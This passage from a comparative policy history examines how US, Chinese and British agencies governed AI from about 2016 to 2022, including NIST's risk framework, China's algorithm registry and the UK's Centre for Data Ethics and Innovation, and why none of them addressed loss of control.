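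The guidance covered only narrow AI outside the government; Trump dealt with agencies' own use of AI in a separate order that December. But in a technical appendix, Vought warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, it might pursue its goals in ways they had not intended. This is close to what AI safety researchers call the alignment problem. He wrote that existing approaches to risk remained relevant because delegating decisions to people carries some of the same dangers, though AI might place new demands on those approaches. For high-risk applications, he suggested that agencies consider backup systems and ways to limit what a failing system could do.

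The budget office knew of the problem and passed it to regulators as one more item in a cost-benefit analysis. This supports the prediction that offices in charge of AI policy restate AI risk as something they can already handle. The support is not strong, because Trump had told the budget office to look for ways to reduce barriers to AI, and an office with different expertise might have written much the same guidance under that instruction.

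Vought also asked agencies for plans listing the statutes that let them regulate AI, the information they collected from private developers, their priorities, any rules that hindered AI, and any new rules they were considering. The plans would have amounted to a survey of federal power over AI if all of them had arrived. Agencies did not have to list dangers they lacked the power to address.

The plans were due on 17 May 2021, four months after Joe Biden succeeded Trump. *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*, a note by the law firm Wiley, had pointed out that the timing left the work to a new administration. *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University, reported that 88 percent of the agencies it examined had failed to provide a plan. This suggests that even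 OMB, one of the most powerful offices in the White House, had trouble getting regulators to work on a question that was no agency's main job.

Critics disagreed about how much the guidance mattered. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* called it reasoned and nuanced but raised concerns about its long-term effect on regulation. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) recounts an argument by Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, that Barack Obama and Trump both took a "light touch" and put growth first. If he is right, two presidents who agreed on little else wanted roughly the same thing from AI policy. That fits Krasner's view that leaders set the questions, but also the view that the same science office gave both presidents similar advice.

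### What Congress added

Congress wrote much of this arrangement into law on 1 January 2021, when it passed the National AI Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act created the National AI Initiative Office and required a committee of agencies to write a strategic plan within two years. OSTP led the committee jointly with Commerce, Energy or the National Science Foundation, which took turns. The plan had to cover research priorities, data, computing, education, and research on ethics, safety and bias. The initiative's purposes, as listed in the United States Code, were leadership in research, leadership in trustworthy AI, a prepared workforce, and better coordination between civilian and military research.

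Congress chose these agencies partly because of how it divides its own work. The Act drew in part on a House bill of the same name, the U.S. Congress' *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020), which the leaders of the House science committee introduced. Their committee oversees OSTP, NIST, the National Science Foundation and much energy research, and they gave the work to those bodies. A bill to license AI developers would probably have had to go through other committees as well, giving more people the chance to stop it.

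Congress had at least asked its new advisory committee about progress toward artificial general intelligence. The committee's first report was due by 1 January 2022, but DeFranco and Biersmith date its launch to April 2022, so Congress had no answer from it by the deadline.

Under Biden, OSTP shifted its emphasis from research leadership to civil rights. In October 2022 it published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles on discrimination, privacy, explanations and the right to deal with a human being. Its remit was the same as under Trump, and it still lacked power over companies. This is some of the better evidence for Krasner from these years, since the same office remained in charge while the president, the office's leadership and the question it worked on all changed. However, neither administration used the office to seek power over the most capable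 models.

### Why NIST got the risk framework

Congress gave the main task on AI risk to NIST, which develops measurements, tests and technical standards but is not a regulator. Most companies deal with it because its work is useful to them. In 2014 it had published a voluntary framework for managing cybersecurity risk, which many companies adopted, and in 2020 it published a similar one for privacy. It had also helped lead the 2016 subcommittee and written the 2019 standards plan, so Congress could give it the AI work without creating a new body.

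American law also favours this approach. Since 1996 federal agencies have generally had to use voluntary standards, which industry and other interested groups agree on, rather than standards the government writes alone. NIST's lack of enforcement powers could even help, because companies may be more willing to describe their failures to a body that cannot fine them, but NIST learns only what they choose to tell it.

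The Act gave NIST two years to work on a voluntary framework for managing the risks of "trustworthy" AI systems. Under the U.S. Code, the framework had to define terms such as safety and fairness, include case studies, incorporate industry's best practices, and avoid requiring any particular product. Congress authorised about $391 million for NIST's AI work over five years. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021) described this as $400 million that Congress had appropriated, but an authorisation only permits later spending, and Congress still had to appropriate the money each year.

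NIST's remit allowed it to study catastrophic risk. Congress let the director support research on the safety and robustness of AI, and on any other area the director thought critical to trustworthy AI. In August 2022 it also explicitly allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying how AI systems fail or come under attack. NIST could have used these powers to look for dangerous capabilities in the largest models if their developers agreed to take part.

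### Risk and harm in the 2022 drafts

NIST published the first full draft of the framework in March 2022, a second in August, and the final version on 26 January 2023. In the March draft, it described risk as the extent to which a possible event could harm someone or something, which depends on how bad the event would be and how likely it is. In the August draft, it adapted a definition from an international standard, combining an event's probability with the size of its consequences, which could be good or bad.

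This definition works well when there is a record of past failures. A bank can count how often its model wrongly refuses loans and estimate what each mistake costs. There is no such record for loss of control over a future system, so the probability is mostly a matter of judgement. NIST acknowledged in the final version that some risks are hard to measure, and that being unable to measure a risk doesn't show that it is high or low.

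NIST sorted harm by who or what suffered it. People could lose their rights, safety or economic opportunities, groups could face discrimination, and a society could suffer damage to its democracy. Organisations could lose money or reputation. The broadest category, called harm to a "system" in March and to an "ecosystem" in August, included damage to global finance or supply chains. The scheme could therefore cover a national disaster, but it had no separate category for loss of human control.

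In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Anthony Barrett, Dan Hendrycks, Jessica Newman and Brandie Nonnecke urged NIST to include factors that could lead to catastrophe in risk assessments, and to have developers report them. NIST's August draft did say that if an AI system presented catastrophic risks, its developers should safely stop developing and deploying it until they could manage those risks. NIST kept this advice, with small changes, in the final version.

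This went further than a standards body's remit would lead one to expect. But NIST did not define "catastrophic", set a threshold or describe a test, and it left each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate. Most of the framework concerned four continuing activities: governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. A company could do all four and conclude that its own model was safe enough to release.

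NIST also could not make a company follow any of them. It had no power to make a developer submit a model for testing, report an accident, disclose how it had trained a system, or delay a release. *Incentives or Obligations?* (Fryc) describes how state legislatures later gave the framework some legal force by referring to it in their own laws. At the federal level, it remained weak enough that in 2026 Ted Lieu introduced a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives titled *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. NIST set up a centre for testing advanced models only after the framework was finished.

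### Powers over products, but not over general capabilities

The 2016 subcommittee had expected American regulators to deal with AI inside the products they already supervised, and several had strong powers to do so. None of these powers depended on how capable a model was.

| Federal body | What it could do | What brought an AI system within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Have unsafe vehicles recalled | Its use in a motor vehicle |
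| Federal Aviation Administration | Permit, restrict or forbid flights | Its use in an aircraft |
| Food and Drug Administration | Inspect manufacturers and keep a product off the market | Its sale as a medical device |
| Federal Trade Commission | Demand company records and sue | Deception, unfair treatment of consumers or unfair competition |
| Commerce Department's export office | Require a licence for an export | The technology, its destination or its intended use |

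In the United States in 2022, a developer needed no licence to release a language model that could help a novice write malicious software but was not part of a car, an aircraft or a medical device. No civilian agency had a duty to test such a model first. The Federal Trade Commission could order the company to answer questions about its business and could sue if it lied to customers about the model's safety, but the commission had no mandate to examine a model merely because of what the model might be able to do. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required assessments of catastrophic risks but did not fill this gap.

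In September 2016 the Transportation Department published a policy on automated vehicles that discussed new powers it might seek to keep them safe. Its officials were responsible for reducing road deaths, which the government counts every year, and they could see how a new kind of car might require new powers. No civilian department had a similar responsibility for what a general-purpose model could do.

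Before 2023, the president may already have had the power to demand information from AI developers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require companies to report on industries that matter to national defence, and the Commerce Department had long used it for surveys. In October 2023, the White House's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used the Act to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Some lawyers doubted that the Act allowed this, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. But the Act was more than seventy years old when Biden used it, so the lack of a reporting duty before 2023 can't be put down to missing legislation alone, since imposing one also depended on a president wanting the information.

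## China, 2017 to 2022: three agencies with three approaches

Before 2023, no American civilian agency required developers of general-purpose models to report on what they were building. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, did collect this kind of information, though for its own reasons. From March 2022, it required companies to register many of the algorithms that decide what people see online and to report which data they had trained them on. The Chinese government had first put a different body in charge of AI.

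The State Council, China's cabinet, gave the Ministry of Science and Technology the job of carrying out its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. The plan called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, according to *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy. A high-level group on science reform would settle the major questions, while the ministry would house the office that carried out the plan and run the large research programmes with other departments. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reported that Wang Zhigang, a vice-minister at the ministry, described the plan as a major step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

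The State Council also wanted the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". It scheduled the first ethical norms for 2020 and, for 2025, the first AI laws and the ability to assess and control AI's security. It listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study. This may mean robots departing from the purposes people gave them, but the English wording is unclear. But its priority was employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. It also hoped AI would help maintain social stability by detecting changes in what groups of people thought and felt.

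An official could find support in this plan for almost any question about AI. By the end of 2021, three parts of the bureaucracy had each developed an approach. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, compared them in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022).

### Ethics for researchers and companies

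The science ministry worked partly through a committee of experts on AI governance, formed in February 2019 to address legal and ethical issues (Liu, 2019, *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*). That June the committee issued eight principles, including fairness, privacy and shared responsibility. The fifth was that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable", in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), which uses the slash because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The eighth was that people involved in AI should keep studying "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI".

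Loss of control would fit under that heading, but the committee assigned no one to do the research. It relied on companies to apply the principles. A year later its head, Xue Lan, said that more companies had written internal policies based on the principles but that firms needed to be more proactive, especially on privacy (Yicai Global, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*).

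The committee was more explicit about control in September 2021. The National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) gives people the right to shut down an AI system at any time and requires everyone working with AI to "Ensure that AI is always under human control". It also lists eighteen more specific norms. Another translation, the Chinese central government's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), calls on those who manage AI to set up early warning of risks, suppliers to prepare for emergencies, and researchers to strengthen their "self-discipline". The committee specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

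The ministry's work on ethics reviews was more forceful. In July 2021 it drafted guidance that called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up research ethics committees. Hospitals have long used such committees to approve experiments on patients, and China had reason to want more of them after the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.

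The CCP Central Committee and the State Council published the final version, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, in March 2022. Under the *Opinions*, organisations working in the life sciences, medicine or AI "shall establish" review committees, and anyone doing research with high ethical risks must register it. Officials could stop a project, recover its funding, or bar the people responsible from state-funded research for a time.

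Most of these powers went to other bodies. The science ministry ran the secretariat of a national ethics commission, while local governments and the departments in charge of each industry handled supervision and punishment. A translator's note in *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation of the ministry's draft from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says the final issuers downgraded the text from "Guiding Opinions" to the less authoritative "Opinions". The label probably mattered less than the new signatories, who outranked the ministry. But the commission still had to decide which research counted as high-risk, and detailed rules for the reviews took effect only in December 2023.

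In each of these documents, the danger comes mainly from how researchers and companies behave. A ministry that funded research already had ways to deal with that behavior.

### Feeds, deepfakes and public opinion

The cyberspace regulator's work on algorithms grew out of a dispute about news. In 2017 the party turned on ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, because algorithms decided what each user of its news apps would read. Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that party officials thought this threatened their ability to set the agenda of public discussion. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio). The regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms in August 2021, and the final version took effect on 1 March 2022.

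Under the rules in DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), companies must "vigorously disseminate positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content that suits the official line. They must be able to intervene manually in what an algorithm selects, and must fill prominent places such as front pages and lists of popular searches with material that fits "mainstream value orientations". They may not use algorithms to fake likes or manipulate search rankings in order to influence public opinion.

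The regulator also dealt with matters far from propaganda. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to receive an explanation when an algorithm had a major influence on their interests. Delivery platforms had to protect their workers' pay and rest, and online sellers could not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Sheehan traces the worker protections to journalists and academics who had documented food couriers' dangerous schedules, and the pricing rules to a wider crackdown on technology companies in 2021. The final version dropped the August draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags".

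The main new tool was a registry. Companies had to file any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could influence what people think or bring them together to act. They also had to assess the algorithm's security. They had to file within ten working days after the service began, and officials had to accept a filing if the paperwork was complete, so the registry did not work as a licence. Fines ran from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about 1,500 to 15,000 dollars), a small amount for a large platform. The regulator could also impose a more serious penalty by ordering a platform to stop updating its content.

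The regulator had these powers before its staff knew much about the technology. According to Sheehan, some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm. When officials first met companies to discuss the filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and company representatives resorted to metaphors to explain the algorithms.

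The regulator handled fabricated content in a similar way. It called the subject "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent had popularised and that is milder than "deepfakes". It adopted the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They covered programs that generate text, including chatbots, as well as images, video and sound. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) required providers to verify users' identities, label content that might mislead the public, and keep to "the correct political direction". Providers also had to assess the security of tools that edited faces or voices, or that generated content which might affect national security or the nation's image. As with recommendation algorithms, they had to register if their service could influence opinion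 or mobilise people.

### Certificates for trustworthy AI

The third approach came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The ministry was responsible for growth and had followed the State Council's plan with a three-year programme for the AI industry. The programme, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), included measurable targets for 2020.

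In July 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a research laboratory of the online retailer JD, published China's first white paper on trustworthy AI. The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) identified stability, explainability and fairness as the main concerns. It focused on the risk that AI products would fail, discriminate or leak data, and that people would stop trusting them. In *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (2023), Wang Yuntao of CAICT later gave the example of RealAI, a company that had reportedly unlocked 19 phones with glasses designed to fool their face recognition.

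Trustworthy AI was a familiar idea in the West, and MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021) describes most work on it as an effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Safety researchers who worry about loss of control want the same thing. But the academy started with products that companies were already selling. In November 2021, it worked with a government-sponsored industry alliance to issue its first certificates for facial recognition systems. The following March, it opened a separate assessment of how apps handle facial data. Developers "can apply" for it, according to Trivium China's *Watching the face watchers* (2022).

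The academy could not compel anyone to take part. Sheehan thought the certificates might encourage research into how AI models reach their results, or might only give officials a way to extract money and favours, depending on how rigorous the tests were. As of January 2022, the industry ministry's leaders had issued no policy of their own on trustworthy AI.

### Three meanings of "controllable"

In October 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, to ensure that AI was secure, reliable and controllable, a goal similar to one in the 2017 plan. All three bodies worked under this instruction, but each interpreted control as something it already knew how to pursue. The science ministry's experts told people to keep the ability to switch AI off. The cyberspace regulator concentrated on controlling what algorithms spread, and the academy treated controllability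 as something engineers could test in a product. In Wang's slides, "loss of control" refers to accidents involving Tesla cars.

Some of these officials and experts knew about the larger worry. An earlier white paper by the academy on AI security, excerpted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in its account of public concern about AI. The 2021 white paper recommended a cautious approach to AGI research, according to the summary accompanying its English translation. This went further than the American committee that in 2016 had wanted such concerns to have little effect on current policy. But the academy could not make laboratories follow this advice, and its certificates covered other matters. It later gave the subject more attention, and ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* presents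 one result.

If in 2022 a Chinese laboratory had trained a far more capable model than any before it and used it only for its own research, it would have had nothing to register with the cyberspace regulator, whose rules covered online services. The regulator's officials recognised part of this gap in 2023, when they noticed that the deep synthesis rules missed offline services. Under the ethical norms, the laboratory would have been expected to keep the model under human control, but it would have faced no penalty for failing to do so. The academy could have tested the model if the laboratory had asked. The guidance on ethics reviews came closest to controlling such research, because officials could stop work that violated it, but the laboratory's own committee would probably have been the first to judge the danger.

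No Chinese laboratory was known to have such a model in 2022, whereas recommendation algorithms already influenced what hundreds of millions of people read, so it was reasonable for a regulator to begin with them. This is a less convincing explanation for why the regulator left out capability when it ranked algorithms by risk. Its criteria included influence on opinion, type of content, number of users and importance of the data, and it could easily have added how capable a system was.

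### How the cyberspace regulator came to lead

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers, through which Chinese AI rules pass in no fixed order. A change in the world, such as a new business model or a leap in what AI can do, creates a problem. The priorities of Xi and the party determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies argue about what to do, and ministries and party bodies turn some of their ideas into rules. Xi has dictated policy on some subjects, including Covid lockdowns, but Sheehan found little sign that he had done so on AI. State media had not credited him with directing the rules, and many provisions came from academics and think tanks.

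This gave the agencies room to compete, and each tried to get the leadership to adopt its own projects. The cyberspace regulator was the most successful. It brought issues to the Central Committee and drafted the rules once the committee had approved them, often using experts from think tanks affiliated with the industry and science ministries. Then it invited other agencies to sign the final rules, which gave them a stake in the result and added their enforcement powers to its own. The market regulator, for example, was one of the four agencies that signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the final version had a new article against monopolistic behaviour. The science ministry signed neither those rules nor the ones on deep synthesis.

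The science ministry signed the regulator's three-year roadmap for governing algorithms, along with the industry ministry, the party's propaganda department and five other bodies. The roadmap, dated September 2021, lists "ideological security" first among the things that the misuse of algorithms endangers, ahead of fairness and users' rights. But the Chinese text printed with DigiChina's *Translation* (2021) also calls for trustworthy algorithms, the academy's term, and for companies to set up ethics reviews, the science ministry's tool. Sheehan thinks the two ministries probably asked for these additions. The regulator kept the ethics reviews in both sets of binding rules, as one item in a long list of duties that also included registering users and preventing fraud.

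By January 2022 the regulator had an advantage over the other two agencies. Sheehan attributed this to its having the most developed rules, the fit between those rules and a leadership that was intervening more directly in technology companies, and its greater power in the bureaucracy. It doubles as the office of a party commission that Xi chairs, and every province has a cyberspace office. In April 2022, soon after the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect, these offices received orders for a national enforcement campaign, as DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022) records. At the time, the science ministry was still asking companies to supervise themselves.

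The regulator required companies to explain their algorithms, but the academy was likely to set the standards for a good explanation. Sheehan also expected the regulator's lead to weaken if attention moved from online content to cars, medicine or the most advanced research. The party leadership reorganised the science ministry in 2023, which changed the competition among the agencies again.

The Chinese case suggests that a lack of power does not fully explain why American agencies neglected loss of control. China's cyberspace regulator could demand information about training data, inspect companies and suspend services, and security was part of its mission. But its officials used those powers mainly to find out how algorithms affected public opinion.

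The case also supports the prediction that agencies that share responsibility for AI will each ask their own question, since three agencies responded to the same leader's instruction with different work. Krasner could answer that the leadership still chose among them. The Central Committee approved the regulator's proposals, and according to Sheehan, the party's overriding aim in regulating AI was to control information. This evidence suggests that the leaders decided which of the agencies' questions would lead to binding rules.

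The rules on food couriers are harder to explain by which agency owned AI policy. Couriers' working hours were outside the regulator's mission, but it wrote rules about them after a public outcry. An agency can therefore take up a question outside its usual work when enough people press for an answer. In China before 2023, there was no comparable pressure over loss of control of AI.

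## The United Kingdom, 2017 to 2022: a growth unit and a data-ethics centre

In 2018 the British government gave a small organisation, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the job of looking for gaps in the rules on AI, including gaps that future technology might open. This made the Centre more likely than most bodies anywhere to ask who would deal with a highly capable system that its developers could not control. It grew to 46 staff, but they worked mostly on the use of data about people. This focus came from the industrial policy that produced the Centre and the ministry that ran it.

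### A review of how to grow the industry

Theresa May's government identified AI as a promising industry in a January 2017 discussion paper on industrial strategy. In March it announced a review of how AI could best "thrive and grow" in Britain, by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran the AI company BenevolentTech. Their report that October made 18 recommendations, according to the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017). These included industry-funded master's degrees, conversion courses for people from other fields, more data from publicly funded research, and a national institute for AI. Pesenti summarised the aims as better access to data, more people with AI skills, and wider use of the technology.

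Hall and Pesenti wanted data to be used safely and fairly, so that people and organisations could have confidence in its use. Nobody had asked them whether some kinds of AI might be too dangerous to build, and the question would have been out of place in a review of how to grow an industry.

In November 2017 the government published its Industrial Strategy, which made AI and data one of four "grand challenges" for the economy. The AI Sector Deal, a package of commitments agreed with the industry, followed in April 2018 and promised up to £950 million of support. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies, concludes in its history of these years that the government put growth of the AI sector above its other aims. It also argues that ministers wanted to promote the use of AI and had little interest in shaping how companies developed it.

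The business and digital ministries set up the Office for AI as a joint unit to carry out the deal. Its mission was to "drive responsible and innovative uptake of AI technologies" by working with organisations, fostering growth and following up recommendations on data, skills and adoption. This gave it little reason to study a system that nobody was yet trying to sell. The office also served as the AI Council's secretariat.

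The office's later work on regulation followed the same pattern. In July 2022 it and its parent ministries proposed that existing regulators concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). Loss of control would presumably have counted as hypothetical, although the 2021 strategy had included a passage on AGI. The advice made sense for a medicines or finance regulator, which could have done little about AGI anyway, but it came from the one unit that was supposed to look across all the regulators' areas.

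### An ethics centre inside the digital ministry

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation instead came from arguments about data. In June 2017 the British Academy and the Royal Society, the national academies for the humanities and the sciences, published a joint report on how to govern the use of data. The governing party made a manifesto commitment on data ethics the same year. When the digital ministry, DCMS, consulted on the new Centre, the two academies replied that the plans mirrored many of the aspirations in their report. A House of Commons committee noted in a report that the government had reached this point only "after some false starts".

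In its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* (2018), which opened that June and ran for twelve weeks, DCMS proposed three functions for the Centre. The Centre would analyse and anticipate gaps in regulation, including by looking out for new technologies, agree and set out best practice, for instance by helping industries write codes of conduct, and advise the government on where to act. It would not regulate anybody, because DCMS thought any new powers should go to existing regulators.

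More than a hundred organisations and individuals responded, and they disagreed about how the Centre should combine the two aims in its name, ethics and innovation. Some businesses complained that the plans concentrated on ethics and paid too little attention to innovation. Charities, campaign groups and academics saw a possible tension between the two aims, and doubted that the Centre could challenge unethical practice while keeping close links with industry.

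The government replied in November, in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), that ethics and innovation supported each other. It said that clear ethical guidelines would give companies and the public the confidence needed for growth, and that well-functioning markets would give people valuable services. It accepted that conflicts of interest could arise, particularly over data sharing, and thought the Centre could help by bringing the sides together.

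This was a better answer to the businesses than to the charities. Trust helps sell products, so a company may well gain from following an ethical code. But the charities were worried about profitable practices that customers do not notice or cannot avoid, and bringing people together does not stop a company that prefers to continue them. The final terms of reference also required the Centre to consider how its advice would affect Britain's attractiveness to investors, but contained no matching instruction to challenge companies.

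The Centre had little formal independence. It was an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the ministry's civil servants. In June DCMS had said that the chair would set the Centre's direction "in dialogue with" the secretary of state, but by November the chair had to agree the annual work programme with the secretary of state. Lord Ashton, a junior DCMS minister, defended this rule in the House of Lords by saying that once the secretary of state had settled the programme, "what the centre says will not be up to him" (Parallel Parliament, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2018).

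That protects the Centre's answers but lets the minister choose the questions. The government had chosen the first two subjects, online targeting and bias in algorithms, before it announced the board. Ashton added that, as far as he was aware, the Centre had no power to demand information. The Centre had £9 million for three years, about 1% of the value of the sector deal.

Baroness O'Neill, a philosopher, objected in the chamber to the idea of "data ethics". She argued that such phrases "ultimately mean nothing", because ethics is about what people do. Ashton agreed with her, but the centre kept its name.

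### How six themes sorted the questions

DCMS proposed six themes as a starting point for the Centre's projects. The table pairs each theme with the part of a powerful general-purpose model that it might have covered.

| Theme | What DCMS had in mind | What it might cover in a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Using data on behaviour and emotions to recommend, influence or manipulate | Persuasion tailored to one person |
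| Fairness | Algorithms that repeat or strengthen past bias | Prejudiced answers about groups of people |
| Transparency | Decisions that nobody can explain, and how far humans should control them | Advice whose basis nobody can trace |
| Liability | Who is responsible when an autonomous system goes wrong | Who pays after an accident |
| Data access | Ways to share data safely between organisations | Who can obtain training data |
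| Ownership | Rights over data, computer code and AI's inventions | Copyright in the training text |

In most of these cases, somebody holds data and uses it to make a decision about a person or to influence that person. A model that could help someone break into a power grid fits none of them well. It might use no personal data, treat everyone alike and have an undisputed owner. Work on the liability theme would help settle who paid for the damage, but it wouldn't require anyone to find out beforehand what the model could do. DCMS did ask "when and to what extent we should retain human control over decision-making", but it was thinking of decisions that people can't interpret, such as the rejection of a job application.

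DCMS also wrote that it was often the applications of AI that needed governing, "not the technologies themselves". This was sensible in 2018, because similar software can recommend a film or diagnose a cancer, and the stakes depend on the use. But the principle left the same gap as the American rules on products, since no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model until someone had applied it to a particular use.

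DCMS naturally saw AI as a data issue, having just taken a new Data Protection Act through Parliament. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates under that Act, saw AI the same way. Its *Response to DCMS consultation on the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* listed AI's new challenges as fairness, transparency, people's reasonable expectations, profiling and automated decisions. This is fairly good evidence for the prediction that owners of AI policy restate AI risk as something their existing powers can address.

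But parliamentary committees, which had no ministry to defend, had similar priorities. Ritchie and colleagues report that in April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI considered machines far more intelligent than people and decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". It put bias, privacy and the market power of technology companies first. A centre that answered to Parliament would therefore probably have started with the same subjects. The Commons committee came somewhat closer to the models themselves. It suggested that the new body might focus on continuing research, and cited a Royal Society proposal to study how robust, secure and interpretable algorithms were.

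Nothing in the Centre's terms ruled out work on loss of control. DCMS wanted it to anticipate long-term issues, particularly those that required action today, and loss of control could have counted as one of these, since the government needed years to hire engineers. The organisations that responded included DeepMind, a London AI company whose founders wanted to build AGI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studied AI's long-term effects. The government's summary of responses lists calls to examine data monopolies, predictive policing, political campaigning and automated recruitment, but does not mention loss of control. The two organisations may not have raised it, or officials may have left it out of the summary.

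Ashton gave another reason for looking at the present when a peer compared the Centre with Britain's regulator of fertility treatment and embryo research. He said people had debated much of that science in advance, but AI was already operating, so the government had no chance "to sit back, think about it in theory". He was right about facial recognition and credit scoring, but the comparison fitted AGI better than he acknowledged, since in 2018 there was still time to think before anyone built it.

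The next prime minister, Boris Johnson, did bring up extreme risks in a 2019 speech to the United Nations, wondering whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". Ritchie and colleagues note that this did not immediately lead to any policy. Krasner could reply that a joke in a speech is not an instruction, and that Johnson never told anyone to investigate. Even so, neither of the bodies responsible for AI made the question a priority after a prime minister had raised it in public.

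### Two reviews and their results

The Centre published its review of online targeting in February 2020. The review examined how platforms use personal data to choose the advertisements and posts each person sees, and how this affects vulnerable people, democracy and discrimination. The Centre made a particular effort to hear from people with poor mental health. It concluded that the major platforms faced too little accountability, and recommended a regulator with powers to demand information and audit algorithms. The regulator should oversee platforms' systems and processes instead of judging categories of content, and should give independent researchers secure access to platform data.

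In its *Two year review* (2021), the Centre wrote that the draft Online Safety Bill had adopted the spirit of these recommendations. It had also advised the communications, data protection and competition regulators to coordinate their work, and they set up a joint forum in 2020. The Centre was judging its own influence, and the government had already proposed an online harms regulator in April 2019. The recommendations probably did more to shape that regulator's powers than to bring it about.

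The second review, on bias in algorithmic decisions, came out in November 2020 and covered policing, local government, finance and recruitment. Its central conclusion was that an organisation remains responsible for its decisions whether people or software make them. The Centre argued that data can also reduce unfairness, because an employer with good records can see that it treats two groups differently, look for the cause and correct it. The review led to work on a transparency standard for the algorithms that public bodies use.

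The Centre used this review to argue against a single new regulator for AI. Because hospitals, banks and police forces would use AI in different ways, it thought the government should help each sector's regulator learn about the technology. This view followed from the four sectors it had studied, each of which already had somebody in charge. Officials who looked only at those sectors would not come across an AI model that belonged to none of them.

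The data frame produced good work. It directed attention to systems already affecting people and to harms that staff could measure. It also led to proposals with legal force, unlike NIST's voluntary framework in the United States. During the pandemic, the Centre advised on the health service's contact-tracing app, which more than 20 million people downloaded and which researchers estimated had prevented almost 600,000 infections. An organisation that had spent those years on AGI would have achieved less by 2021.

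### Ranking risks two at a time

The Centre came closest to surveying the dangers of AI as a whole in June 2020, with its *CDEI AI Barometer* (2020). Over a hundred experts from government, industry, universities and campaign groups considered five sectors: criminal justice, finance, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. The Centre picked sectors that differed, among other things, in how much personal data they used.

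According to the *AI Barometer Report*, staff read the policy and research literature, interviewed experts and wrote a list of 20 to 30 risks for each sector, each in a sentence or two. Panel members then saw two risks at a time in an online survey and chose the one more likely to occur within three years. In criminal justice, for example, one choice was between unclear legal responsibility for algorithm-informed decisions and people gaming an algorithm that scores offenders. In a second survey, panel members chose the risk that would do more harm. About 17 to 20 people answered for each sector, and together they made more than 4,700 comparisons.

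Asking people to compare two things is a good way to collect opinions, because they find it easier than giving one thing a mark out of a hundred. A statistical model turned the choices into scores from 0 to 100. The Centre also tested how consistent the answers were, on a scale where 0.7 is good and 0.8 excellent, and the ten surveys averaged 0.77. It then multiplied each risk's likelihood score by its impact score to find the top five overall, and held workshops to discuss the results.

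Algorithmic bias ranked near the top in almost every sector, and a lack of explanations for what AI systems do was another common concern. The energy panel worried more that companies would use too little AI, which could deprive households of cheaper power and slow cuts in carbon emissions.

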